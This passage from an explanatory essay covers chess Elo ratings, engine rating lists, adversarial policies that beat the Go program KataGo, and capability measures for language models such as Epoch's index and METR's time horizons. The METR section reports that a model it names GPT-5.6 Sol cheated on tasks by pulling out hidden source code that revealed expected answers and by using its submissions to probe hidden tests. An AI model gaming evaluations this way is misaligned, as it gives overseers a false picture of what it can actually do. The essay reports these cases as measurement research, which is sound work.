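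The change affected Nakamura's rating within weeks. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that he scored 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament on Prince Edward Island and lost 3.4 rating points, which implies an expected score of 5.84. If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, his expected score with the cap would have been 5.52, and he would have lost only 0.2 points.

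ChessBase says the change was meant to make it harder for top players to "farm" points from weak opponents. It does, but it also gives the top 70 or so players another reason to play among themselves. If favourites score less than the table predicts, they now lose points on average when they play much weaker opponents. FIDE had considered a stricter rule for rapid and blitz chess. A proposal in FIDE (2024) would have left games unrated when the players were 600 or more points apart and one was rated above 2600. That rule would prevent farming completely, but it would also discard the results that link the top group to everyone else.

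### A machine on the human scale

A strong machine entered these pools as an isolated player. The USCF had a separate Computer Rating Agency, which its board turned into a committee in 1996 (US Chess, 1996), but a machine's rating still depended on the same few human opponents. After 36 games against equal opponents, the rating's standard error is 58 points before allowing for draws. If the opponents average 200 points lower, it is 68. More games would reduce this error, but they would not correct the machine's rating if the opponents' ratings were also too high or too low.

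Machines also changed faster than the update rule could adjust their ratings. Suppose a machine has an accurate rating after 30 games and its builders then add 100 points of strength with faster hardware. Under the current US Chess rules, another 30 games against equal opponents would raise its rating by only about 50 points. By then the builders might well have changed it again. This delay alone could hide the whole gain from an extra doubling of speed. That is one reason to agree with Ken Thompson that ratings become less accurate at the top.

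The cap on new ratings would hold down the rating of a machine much stronger than any person, because the special formula applies to anyone who has won every previous rated game, however many they have played. A new machine without a FIDE rating that beat every grandmaster it met would reach 2700 and stay there until it failed to win a game.

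## Engine rating lists above 3000

Chess programs became too strong to be rated against humans. Regan records that Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½ to ½ in 2005, and that Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2 in 2006. Such matches then became rare, and programs have since earned their ratings almost entirely against other programs. The best programs now have ratings between 3550 and 4100, depending on the list.

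### How testers produce the ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published its rating list from 1984 until the end of 2023. According to an SSDF FAQ from about 1995, members ran the programs at home, usually in matches of 20 games, at 40 moves in two hours. Each program met old opponents as well as new ones, and members avoided matches between programs more than 400 points apart. The association used Elo's formulas to calculate a program's rating from its total score and the average rating of its opponents. Members had played more than 40,000 games this way by the end of 1994. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) still gives two hours for the first 40 moves, by then on computers with eight processor cores.

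The testers noticed that the gap between the top and the bottom of the list shrank as programs played more games, and they suspected a flaw in Elo's system. A simpler explanation is that luck lifts some programs to the top of a new list, as it does with human players, until further games correct their ratings. Mephisto Polgar's rating, for example, fell from 2057 after 94 games to 1973 after 1,693.

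Averaging the opponents' ratings also shrinks the gaps between ratings. A program that plays equally often against an opponent of equal strength and one 400 points weaker should score 70.5 per cent. Its opponents are on average 200 points weaker, but a score of 70.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of only 151 points, so the program's rating comes out 49 points too low.

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) avoid this second problem by fitting all the ratings at once with a program called Bayeselo, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for draws and for White's advantage. The blitz list (CCRL, 2026) covers almost two million games by 2,782 programs. The testers are volunteers with different computers, so they adjust the thinking time to match a reference processor, the Intel i7-4770K. In an older notice, CCRL put the error margin at about 40 points after 200 games and 13 after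 2,000.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) bases its ratings on the games played each season. All programs play on the same powerful server, from openings that the organisers choose, and the two best meet in a final of 100 games. If 80 of those games are draws, the estimated rating difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so a single final can't reliably distinguish programs 20 points apart.

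These methods measure only differences between programs, so the level of each list depends on its anchor. The TCEC list on which Regan found no rating above 3230 followed the ninth season, in late 2016. At about the same time, the Swedish list had Komodo 9.1 at 3366 on a four-core home computer, which was much slower than the TCEC server. Komodo's rating was higher despite the slower computer because the two lists had different anchors.

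New games between engines and people would not easily restore the link. Against a program 800 points stronger, the world champion would score too few points for even a 100-game match to measure the gap well. The champion would also have to agree to play a match while expecting to lose nearly every game.

### The Swedish recalibration of 2000

The Swedish testers tried to keep their list level with human ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six downward corrections between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points. After 1991 the testers left the level unchanged, anchored to 337 tournament games that computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991.

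In August 2000 the association subtracted another 100 points from every rating. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprints the explanation by its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson. He said it had become increasingly obvious that the best programs on the latest hardware did worse against people than the list implied. The association had no recent games of its own against people, so it used about 100 games that computers had played against internationally rated players between 1997 and 2000. These games suggested that the list was about 100 points too high.

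The new anchor was weaker than the old one in some respects. One hundred games leave a standard error of about 35 points before allowing for draws, so the true excess could easily have been 50 points or 150. The human players averaged below 2400, well below the best programs. Karlsson also had to estimate how the programs would have performed on the association's own hardware. By contrast, *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) reports that the ratings of programs relative to one another came from some 90,000 games.

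Karlsson offered three possible causes without choosing between them: a difference between Swedish and international ratings, people learning to play against computers, and a "spreading effect" in a list containing only computers. The first probably explains little. SSDF's FAQ puts American ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones, with a somewhat smaller gap for strong players, and Berliner had put American ratings about 100 points above FIDE's. Swedish ratings were therefore level with FIDE's or slightly lower, so switching to FIDE's scale should have left the list's ratings unchanged or raised them.

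In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a forum post from three months before the correction, Tomic (2000) argued that the spreading effect was real, with top programs rated too high and weak programs too low. Programs of that time had the same strengths, such as short tactics and prepared openings, and the same weakness in long-term strategy. A slightly faster program therefore beat a slower one very regularly, while a human could exploit their shared weakness. If Tomic was right, subtracting 100 points from every rating would leave the gaps between programs too large. He proposed replacing the 400 in the rating formula with a number between 200 and 300, which would shrink all gaps to between 50 and 75 per cent of their size.

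Figures from Sonas allow a rough test. Against people, the top computers performed at 2444 in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and 2709 in 2001–2003, a gain of 265 points. The leader of the Swedish list gained 422 points between the end of 1996 and the end of 2002. The gain against people was 63 per cent of the gain on the list, in the middle of Tomic's range. But the ratio fell from about 80 per cent in the first half of the period to below 40 per cent in the second. People were also learning how to play against computers, which lowers the ratio just as a stretched scale does.

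Sonas gave two further reasons why gains against programs might not carry over. A computer that searches 17 moves ahead finds everything that a 15-move search finds. This matters a great deal against another computer but much less against a person, who looks nowhere near as far ahead. Programmers could also buy their competitors' older products, play thousands of games against them and prepare openings that beat them. He concluded in 2003 that ratings above 2800 did not mean that programs would dominate the best grandmasters, and that "the battle is not over yet". Computers beat Adams and Kramnik within three years, but those results don't supply a good anchor for the ratings either. Hydra's score puts it about 415 points above Adams, with a standard error of roughly 170.

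No later correction against human games covered the Swedish list's final years. Its top rating rose from 2607 at the end of 2000 to 3586 at the end of 2023. If the 63 per cent held throughout, the 2023 leader would have rated about 3220 on the human scale. Nobody can check this figure, and the calculation mainly shows that the uncertainty runs to hundreds of points.

The correction made in 2000 also affects Hippke's comparison of old and new programs. The Swedish rating of 2415 that he uses for Rebel 6.0 almost certainly dates from before the correction, because the best program of 1995 on the same processor was rated only 2306 on the corrected scale. The estimate of 28 per cent for hardware's share of the progress since Rebel is therefore more likely to be right than the estimate of 23 per cent.

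### Current ratings on different lists

Stefan Pohl, a German tester, maintains a list that consists mainly of versions of Stockfish. Each program on it plays 3,000 games against the latest official release and nobody else. Pohl (2026) fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks that realistic human numbers no longer exist for programs of superhuman strength. His list and CCRL's blitz list have these leaders:

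| | Pohl | CCRL blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2026 | 16 May 2026 |
| Leader | Stockfish, development version of 25 October | Stockfish 17.1 |
| Rating | 3914 | 3792 |
| Hardware | Ryzen 9 7945HX, one thread | eight cores, adjusted to an i7-4770K |
| Time for each side | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 2 minutes plus 1 second a move |

The top engines on the two lists are 122 points apart, but they are different versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3857 on Pohl's list, 65 points higher than on CCRL's, even though it ran on one core for Pohl's and eight for CCRL's. The lists also differ in time controls, openings and opponents, so the 65 points can't be attributed to any one of these.

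The range is wider for Stockfish 18, at 540 points. Computer Chess Index rates it between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time control, and Pohl rates it 3875. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives two more ratings, both from games with shuffled starting positions: 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 3829 in a variant called Chess324.

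CCRL's two shuffled lists show how much of such a difference can come from the anchor. Sixteen programs appear on both in the same version. Fifteen of them have between 264 and 286 points more on the Fischer Random list, and Halogen has 187 more. The distances between programs are therefore mostly similar on the two lists, but the ratings are about 275 points higher on the Fischer Random list. The lists also have different leaders. Reckless 0.9.0 is 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 on one and 7 points behind it on the other, though both gaps are within the margins of error.

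### How draws compress the scale

Two strong programs that start from the normal position draw most of their games. Suppose that they draw 96 of 100 games and that one of them wins the other four. It scores 52 points, and the rating difference is

400 × log10(0.52 / 0.48) = 14 points

A program that draws 96 per cent of its games against an opponent and wins the rest scores 52 per cent. It may be much better at avoiding mistakes, since it lost no games, but the rating formula uses only the score, which puts it 14 points ahead. That is the largest gap possible between two programs with 96 per cent draws, and with 90 per cent draws the largest is 35 points. Ratings at the top of a list can therefore stay close together while the programs go on improving, which also contributes to the shrinking gain from each doubling of computing power.

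Many testers have responded by changing the openings. Pohl starts his games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage, and each program plays both sides. Of the 27,000 games on his list, White won 36.4 per cent, 63.4 per cent were draws, and Black won 40 games.

The result then depends on which program wins more often with the advantage and avoids losing more often without it. Against Stockfish 19, Stockfish 16 scored 36.9 per cent with 58.4 per cent draws, so it won about 8 per cent of all games and lost about 34 per cent. Because White won nearly all the decisive games, Stockfish 19 won roughly 68 per cent of its games with White and Stockfish 16 only about 15 per cent. The resulting rating gap is 94 points, which would have been impossible if 90 per cent of the games had been drawn.

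However, this gap predicts the score from openings like Pohl's, and would overstate the difference in games from the normal starting position. Its size also depends on how large an advantage the tester gives White. The programs finish nearly level if that advantage is too small, because almost every game is a draw, or too large, because White wins both games of each pair.

Normalized Elo, the form that the Stockfish testers use for their thresholds, leaves the openings alone and changes the arithmetic. It divides the lead in score by σ, the standard deviation of a single game's result:

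normalized Elo = 347.4 × (score − 0.5) / σ

The constant, 800 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, makes normalized and ordinary Elo nearly equal for close matches without draws. In the example with 96 draws, σ is 0.098 and the lead is 71 normalized points. If the same 52 per cent score came from 52 wins and 48 losses, σ would be 0.5 and the lead would be 14.

A normalized rating difference determines how many games a tester needs to detect it. A lead of two standard errors takes (2 × 347.4 / normalized Elo)² games, which is 96 for the match full of draws and about 2,500 for the match without any. Developers need this number when deciding whether to accept a small change to a program. But the normalized difference no longer predicts the score by itself, since 71 normalized points can mean a score of 52 per cent or 60, depending on how many games are drawn. Normalized differences also don't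 add up along a chain of programs as ordinary ones should, because σ belongs to a particular pair of opponents.

Unbalanced openings require one more adjustment, which is to calculate σ from pairs of games instead of single games. Suppose two programs play 100 openings twice each, with colours reversed. White wins both games in 40 of the pairs, both games are drawn in 50, and in the other 10 the stronger program wins one game and draws the other. It scores 52.5 per cent, an ordinary lead of 17 points. Treating the 200 games as independent gives a lead of 26 normalized points. Calculating σ from pairs gives 82, because the 80 wins by White cancel out within their pairs and add no uncertainty about which program is better. The Stockfish testers use pairs for this reason.

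### The rating ceiling

The limit that draws place on a gap leads to an argument that Elo ratings in chess have a hard ceiling. Regan imagines an engine with rating R that can draw at least a fraction d of its games against any opponent whatever. In the worst case it loses all the others, so its score is d/2. Let x be the rating difference at which the weaker player's expected score is exactly d/2:

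1 / (1 + 10^(x/400)) = d/2

Solving for x gives

x = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

No opponent can earn a rating above R + x by playing this engine, because the opponent would have to score more than 1 − d/2.

| Share of draws the engine can hold, d | Engine's lowest score | Highest possible lead, x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 512 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 191 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 35 |

The assumption about any opponent is a strong one. An engine that always answers the same moves in the same way can lose the same game indefinitely to an opponent who has memorised it. SSDF's testers counted such repeated games because they considered repeated losses a fault of the program. Regan therefore suggests that the engine may have to choose slightly inferior moves at random, so that no opponent can plan for its weaknesses.

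The limit also applies only to rating points earned against that engine. Suppose the engine scores 90 per cent against a weaker program, a lead of 382 points, while a perfect player scores 99 per cent against the same program, a lead of 798. These results put the perfect player 416 points above the engine. If the engine draws 90 per cent of its games against the perfect player, those games put the perfect player at most 35 points ahead. The gap on a rating list falls between these two figures, depending on how many games of each kind the list includes.

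In the ChessBase article *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, puts the limit on Elo ratings at around 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw, so a player who calculates deeply enough can always steer the game to a draw. Much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, which explains the idea of a ceiling at length but derives no number. A reader replied that around 2010 he had extrapolated the share of draws in computer chess games and arrived at a limit of 3800, and that 3700 now seemed closer.

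| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Friedel, from the argument that chess is a draw | about 4000 |
| Reader of Friedel's article, from rising shares of draws | 3700 to 3800 |
| Laskos, from the gains of Komodo 9.3 | 3700 to 3800 |
| Laskos, from the gains of Houdini 3 | about 4870 |
| Houdini 3, with a steady 12 per cent decline per doubling | about 3500 |

Stockfish 13 had a CCRL rating of 3630 in 2021, so the estimate of 3500 is too low as a limit for chess. It may still be correct for Houdini. Matches between copies of one program can reveal a level that the program approaches with more time, but a program with a better evaluation function may approach a higher level.

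Friedel's argument makes some ceiling very likely, but it would work equally well if every rating were 1000 points higher. Sixteen programs already exceed 4000 on CCRL's Fischer Random list. That does not refute him, because he means normal chess and the conventional scale, and another reader pointed out that White might be able to force a win from some of the shuffled positions. But the conventional scale has no firm link to the programs he is writing about, so his figure for the ceiling can't be tested as it stands.

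Perfect play is the upper limit of chess strength regardless of a rating list's anchor or choice of opponents, but it does not correspond to any particular rating. A player that never made a losing move but drew every game would perform exactly at the average rating of its opponents. To score a higher performance rating, it would also have to set problems that they fail to solve.

The ceiling of the pool is the highest rating that any player could reach on a given list, and testers can move it by changing the openings. Suppose that Stockfish 19, rated 3905 on Pohl's list, drew 90 per cent of its games against a perfect player from balanced openings and lost the rest. The perfect player would be rated 3940, or 4096 if harder openings reduced the draws to 50 per cent. Only the second rating would break Friedel's limit, although the players would be the same in both cases.

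### Opponents outside the pool

Regan expected the ceiling to be higher in Go than in chess, because each player makes more than 100 moves in a game of Go and a tiny difference can separate a win from a loss. Go also provides the clearest evidence that an engine far above every rated opponent can still lose to an unrated one.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's network fixed, and each new program, the adversary, learned only from games against KataGo. While searching, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

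The first adversary exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go, under which stones that are certain to be captured still count until the opponent removes them. KataGo ended the game by passing too early. Some Go players considered this a technicality, so Wang and colleagues corrected KataGo's passing and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group.

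This second adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. More search helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when using ten million search steps per move. Yet the adversary played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. People could also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online without help from a computer.

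A score of 97 per cent corresponds to a lead of 604 rating points. A list of only KataGo and the adversary would therefore place the adversary 604 points above one of the strongest Go programs in the world. If the list instead contained only the adversary and competent amateurs, it would place the adversary below the amateurs, and both lists would be correct for the games they covered.

Later attempts to protect KataGo had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each. The first, used by KataGo's developers, added positions with ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training, and the new adversary still won 91 per cent of the games. The second alternated between training KataGo against adversaries and training new adversaries against the result. After nine rounds, the last adversary won 81 per cent. The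 third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and its adversary won 78 per cent.

Some defended programs held up well against the earlier adversaries, so a rating from games against known attackers would have shown a large improvement. The new adversaries mostly found other versions of the same ring attack. Regan's argument requires a guaranteed score against any opponent, but a tester can only measure the score against existing opponents. KataGo's results against people and ordinary programs did not indicate that it would fail this condition.

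Chess testers faced a milder form of the problem in the 1990s, when some programmers supplied their programs with "killer libraries" of openings prepared to beat particular competitors. SSDF disliked these libraries but did not disqualify the games. It tried to give each program as many different opponents as possible, including old programs that the programmer was unlikely to have prepared for. This limits the effect of any one weakness on a program's rating, but it also means that someone who reads only the rating won't see the weakness.

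KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Strength is non-transitive when results form a cycle like this. No set of ratings can describe such a cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the player it beats, and therefore a higher rating than itself.

If each player in the cycle scores 75 per cent against the one it beats, and every pair plays 100 games, all three score 50 per cent overall. The best-fitting ratings are therefore equal and predict an even result in each match, although all three matches end 75 to 25.

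The ratings also depend on which other players are in the pool. Suppose a close copy of B joins, scoring 50 per cent against B and matching B's results against A and C. A now has two opponents that it beats and rises by 44 points, while C has two that it loses to and falls by 44, although neither has become stronger or weaker. The resulting 88-point gap implies that A should score 62 per cent against C, but A still scores only 25 per cent. Engine lists contain many programs that share code or training data with Stockfish, so a program whose style works well against Stockfish can gain points whenever another relative of Stockfish enters the list.

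## Capability indices and task horizons for language models

Language models seldom compete against each other as chess programs do. Testers instead give them benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and record the share each model gets right. A model that scores 80 per cent on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 40 per cent on a hard one, so a general measure of progress has to put the benchmarks on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, does this by combining scores from many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the non-profit testing organisation METR, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both use the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula.

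### Benchmarks as opponents

In the ECI, a benchmark takes the place of the opponent. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Each benchmark also has its own slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The Elo formula uses the same slope for every opponent, 1/173.7 per rating point.

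Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. One ECI point is therefore equivalent to 14 Elo points on WeirdML and 36 on ARC-AGI. The two curves cross at 145.4, so a model at 140 should do better on WeirdML (39 per cent against 25) and a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI (72 against 59). Such a crossing cannot happen in the Bradley–Terry model, where an opponent that is harder for one player is harder for everyone.

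Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a benchmark counts as hard if otherwise capable models do badly on it. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, just as two chess players can be rated through common opponents.

Epoch assumes that noise scatters the scores around the expected score p with a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)). If σ = 0.5/√n, this equals √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of the score in a chess match of n games without draws. Epoch starts by assuming a σ of around 0.1 for a typical benchmark, which makes one benchmark result about as informative as a match of 25 such games. With that σ, a score of 50 per cent on ARC-AGI gives an estimate of a model's capability with a standard error of about 2 points, while at 95 per cent the error is more than 4. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered therefore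 provides little information about the gaps between them, just as a lopsided chess match provides little about the gap between the players.

Perfect scores would cause the same problem as a chess result of 100 to 0. Epoch therefore treats any score above 99.9 per cent as 99.9 and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

The Elo scale needs only one anchor, because the 400 in its formula fixes the size of a point. The ECI formula does not fix that size, so Epoch uses two anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, and the range for any other model describes its position relative to them. The ranges widen above the upper anchor. In Epoch AI's index data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with a 90 per cent range 2.3 points wide. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a range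 from 159.3 to 165.8. Three other models are within 1.5 points of it, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

### Growth of the index and its relation to compute

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Epoch fitted straight lines to the models that set a new record on release, which included 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models.

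At 14 index points a year, the best models gain the equivalent of about 195 Elo points a year against WeirdML and 510 against ARC-AGI. Grace estimates that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The comparison is only formal, because a benchmark is not a chess player, but it helps explain why benchmarks become too easy so quickly.

The statistical model behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the resulting capability scale is linear in the logarithm of training compute. Epoch fits the index only to benchmark scores, not to compute or release dates, so the method does not guarantee this result. The linear relationship also means that a model's odds of success on a given benchmark grow as a power of compute, as playing strength did in Hex.

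The slope has the same problem as the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to historical chess ratings, because training methods have improved along with compute. Reasoning models complicate it further. They also use more compute on each answer, like a chess program given more time to think, and a graph against training compute leaves this out.

### Task length as difficulty

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

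odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and β sets the steepness. At t = h the odds are even. If β is 1, the probability of success is h/(h + t), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the task's length as the opponent's strength. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should then complete two thirds of 8-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks.

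Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in early 2026, roughly fits this case. METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its 80 per cent horizon is about 4 hours.

| | Elo rating | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | player's rating | model's capability | model's horizon |
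| Opponent | another player | a benchmark | a task |
| Source of the opponent's value | game results | model scores | human working times |
| Steepness of the curve | same for everyone | one value per benchmark | one value per model |
| What fixes the scale | one anchor | two models | hours |

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. A model's horizon is therefore given in hours of human work. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unaided for two hours. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so the horizon also does not cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

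Each model attempts each task six times, but these repeated attempts add less information than six independent attempts would. METR gives the example of GPT-5, then rated at 2 hours 17 minutes, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The number of different tasks therefore matters more than the number of attempts, as with repeated chess games.

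Because the curve has only two adjustable values, h and β, a model's 80 per cent horizon can fall when the model gets better at the long tasks it usually fails. METR (2026) describes this odd result in a note on the method's limitations. Suppose a model has h = 4 hours and β = 1, so its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour. If it then improves only on long tasks, the new fit might give h = 5 hours and β = 0.8. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be 5/4^1.25 hours, or 53 minutes, although it had become no worse at short tasks. METR suggests fitting a more flexible curve.

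### When models outgrow the tasks

Measuring a horizon well requires enough tasks of about that length. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which developers also train their models on. The author did not accuse developers of targeting METR's results, but such training can have much the same effect as the openings that chess programmers once prepared against particular competitors.

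In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, corrected or removed other tasks, and switched testing software. These revisions altered the ratings of models that had not themselves changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, while GPT-4's fell. The doubling time of the best horizon since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger task set as nearly saturated.

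Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what the task set could measure. METR's estimate in May was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of five independent tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With β at 1, one standard error either way would put its horizon between 6 and 42 hours. METR's range spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

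The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

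The model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The two values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The upper value is also far longer than nearly all the tasks, so it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

The ECI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 90 per cent range of 5.7 points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. The index therefore appears much more precise than the horizon estimate, although its range accounts for noise in benchmark scores and not for every dispute over whether a score was earned fairly.

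METR has since broadened its tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results from METR's revised tests. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

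According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

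The longer tasks address the shortage at the top but make the scale harder to anchor. The revision relies on estimates of how long some tasks would take people, and judging whether an evaluation is useful is less certain than automatically testing whether a program runs.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Suppose one AI developer keeps its spending constant while another keeps raising it. Better chips and training methods help both, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of a for the first developer and by a larger factor, b, for the second. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, presented in July 2026, Alex Fogelson, Zachary Brown and colleagues asked whether the first developer's models would eventually catch up. The answer depends on how one measures capability.

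If a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap between the two developers always shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit. An unbounded measure P closes the gap only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. It also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

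A simple example shows where the double logarithm comes from. Suppose two developers each start with one unit of compute, and the poorer one doubles it every year while the richer one quadruples it. After t years, the base-2 logarithms of their compute are t and 2t, so a measure that follows the logarithm has a gap of t, which grows forever. Taking the logarithm again gives log2 t and log2 t + 1, so the gap stays at 1. For the gap to disappear, a measure has to grow more slowly than the double logarithm.

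Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. Engines may keep improving with more compute for a very long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. In the invented example below, both developers' programs start out as strong as the champion and gain 50 rating points with every doubling of compute.

| Years | Poorer program's score against the champion | Richer program's score against the champion | Rating gap between the programs | Richer program's score against the poorer |
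|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 91% | 200 | 76% |
| 8 | 91% | 99% | 400 | 91% |
| 16 | 99% | 99.99% | 800 | 99% |

The gap between the two programs' scores against the champion rises to 15 percentage points and then falls to 1. Their rating gap keeps growing, and the program with more computing power beats the other by growing margins. Either program is soon enough for someone who only needs to beat the champion, but beating the other program still takes the one with more computing power.

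Real chess programs gain less from each doubling as compute grows. If the gain shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of doublings, the rating grows like log log C, and the lead of the program with more compute settles at a constant. If the gain shrinks by about 12 per cent with each doubling, as Houdini's did, the rating has a limit and the lead eventually vanishes. A rating ceiling caused by draws would have the same effect. The argument that strength is unbounded therefore works better for a game without draws, which is the case Fogelson and colleagues use when they state it formally.

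For language models, a small change in the measure can reverse the conclusion about whether developers converge. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so all developers' scores should converge on that limit. The number of nines in a model's reliability, which goes from two at 99 per cent to three at 99.9, has no limit. The ECI also has no maximum, although Epoch calculates it entirely from bounded scores. If it stays linear in log compute, the richer developer's lead on it will grow without limit.

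The time horizon is also unbounded. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the model fails each with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = log 0.5 / log(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. This length can keep growing as the error rate approaches zero.

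This explains the form of the trend but not its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate from a standard scaling law for language models that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, doubling the horizon every four months would require compute to grow 729,000-fold each year, far faster than it actually grows. The calculation may overstate the compute needed, partly because models can notice and correct mistakes, so a single failed step does not ruin the task.

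The appropriate measure depends on what the capability is for. A programmer who checks a model's code every few hours gains little from better models once nearly all of the code is right, while one who wants to delegate ever longer projects continues to benefit. The same distinction applies to restrictions on a rival's access to chips. If a dangerous capability, such as automating a phishing campaign, requires only a fixed level of skill, restrictions delay the rival but do not stop it permanently. If the danger depends on staying ahead of a defender who is also improving, a lead in compute can matter for much longer.

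### What the chess comparison leaves out

Elo's remark that only differences are significant applies to the ECI too. For the same reason, some errors in the horizon don't affect its doubling time. If METR's human testers took three times as long as experienced staff would on every task, all horizons would be three times too long but would still double at the same rate. The error would affect the trend only if that factor differed between short and long tasks.

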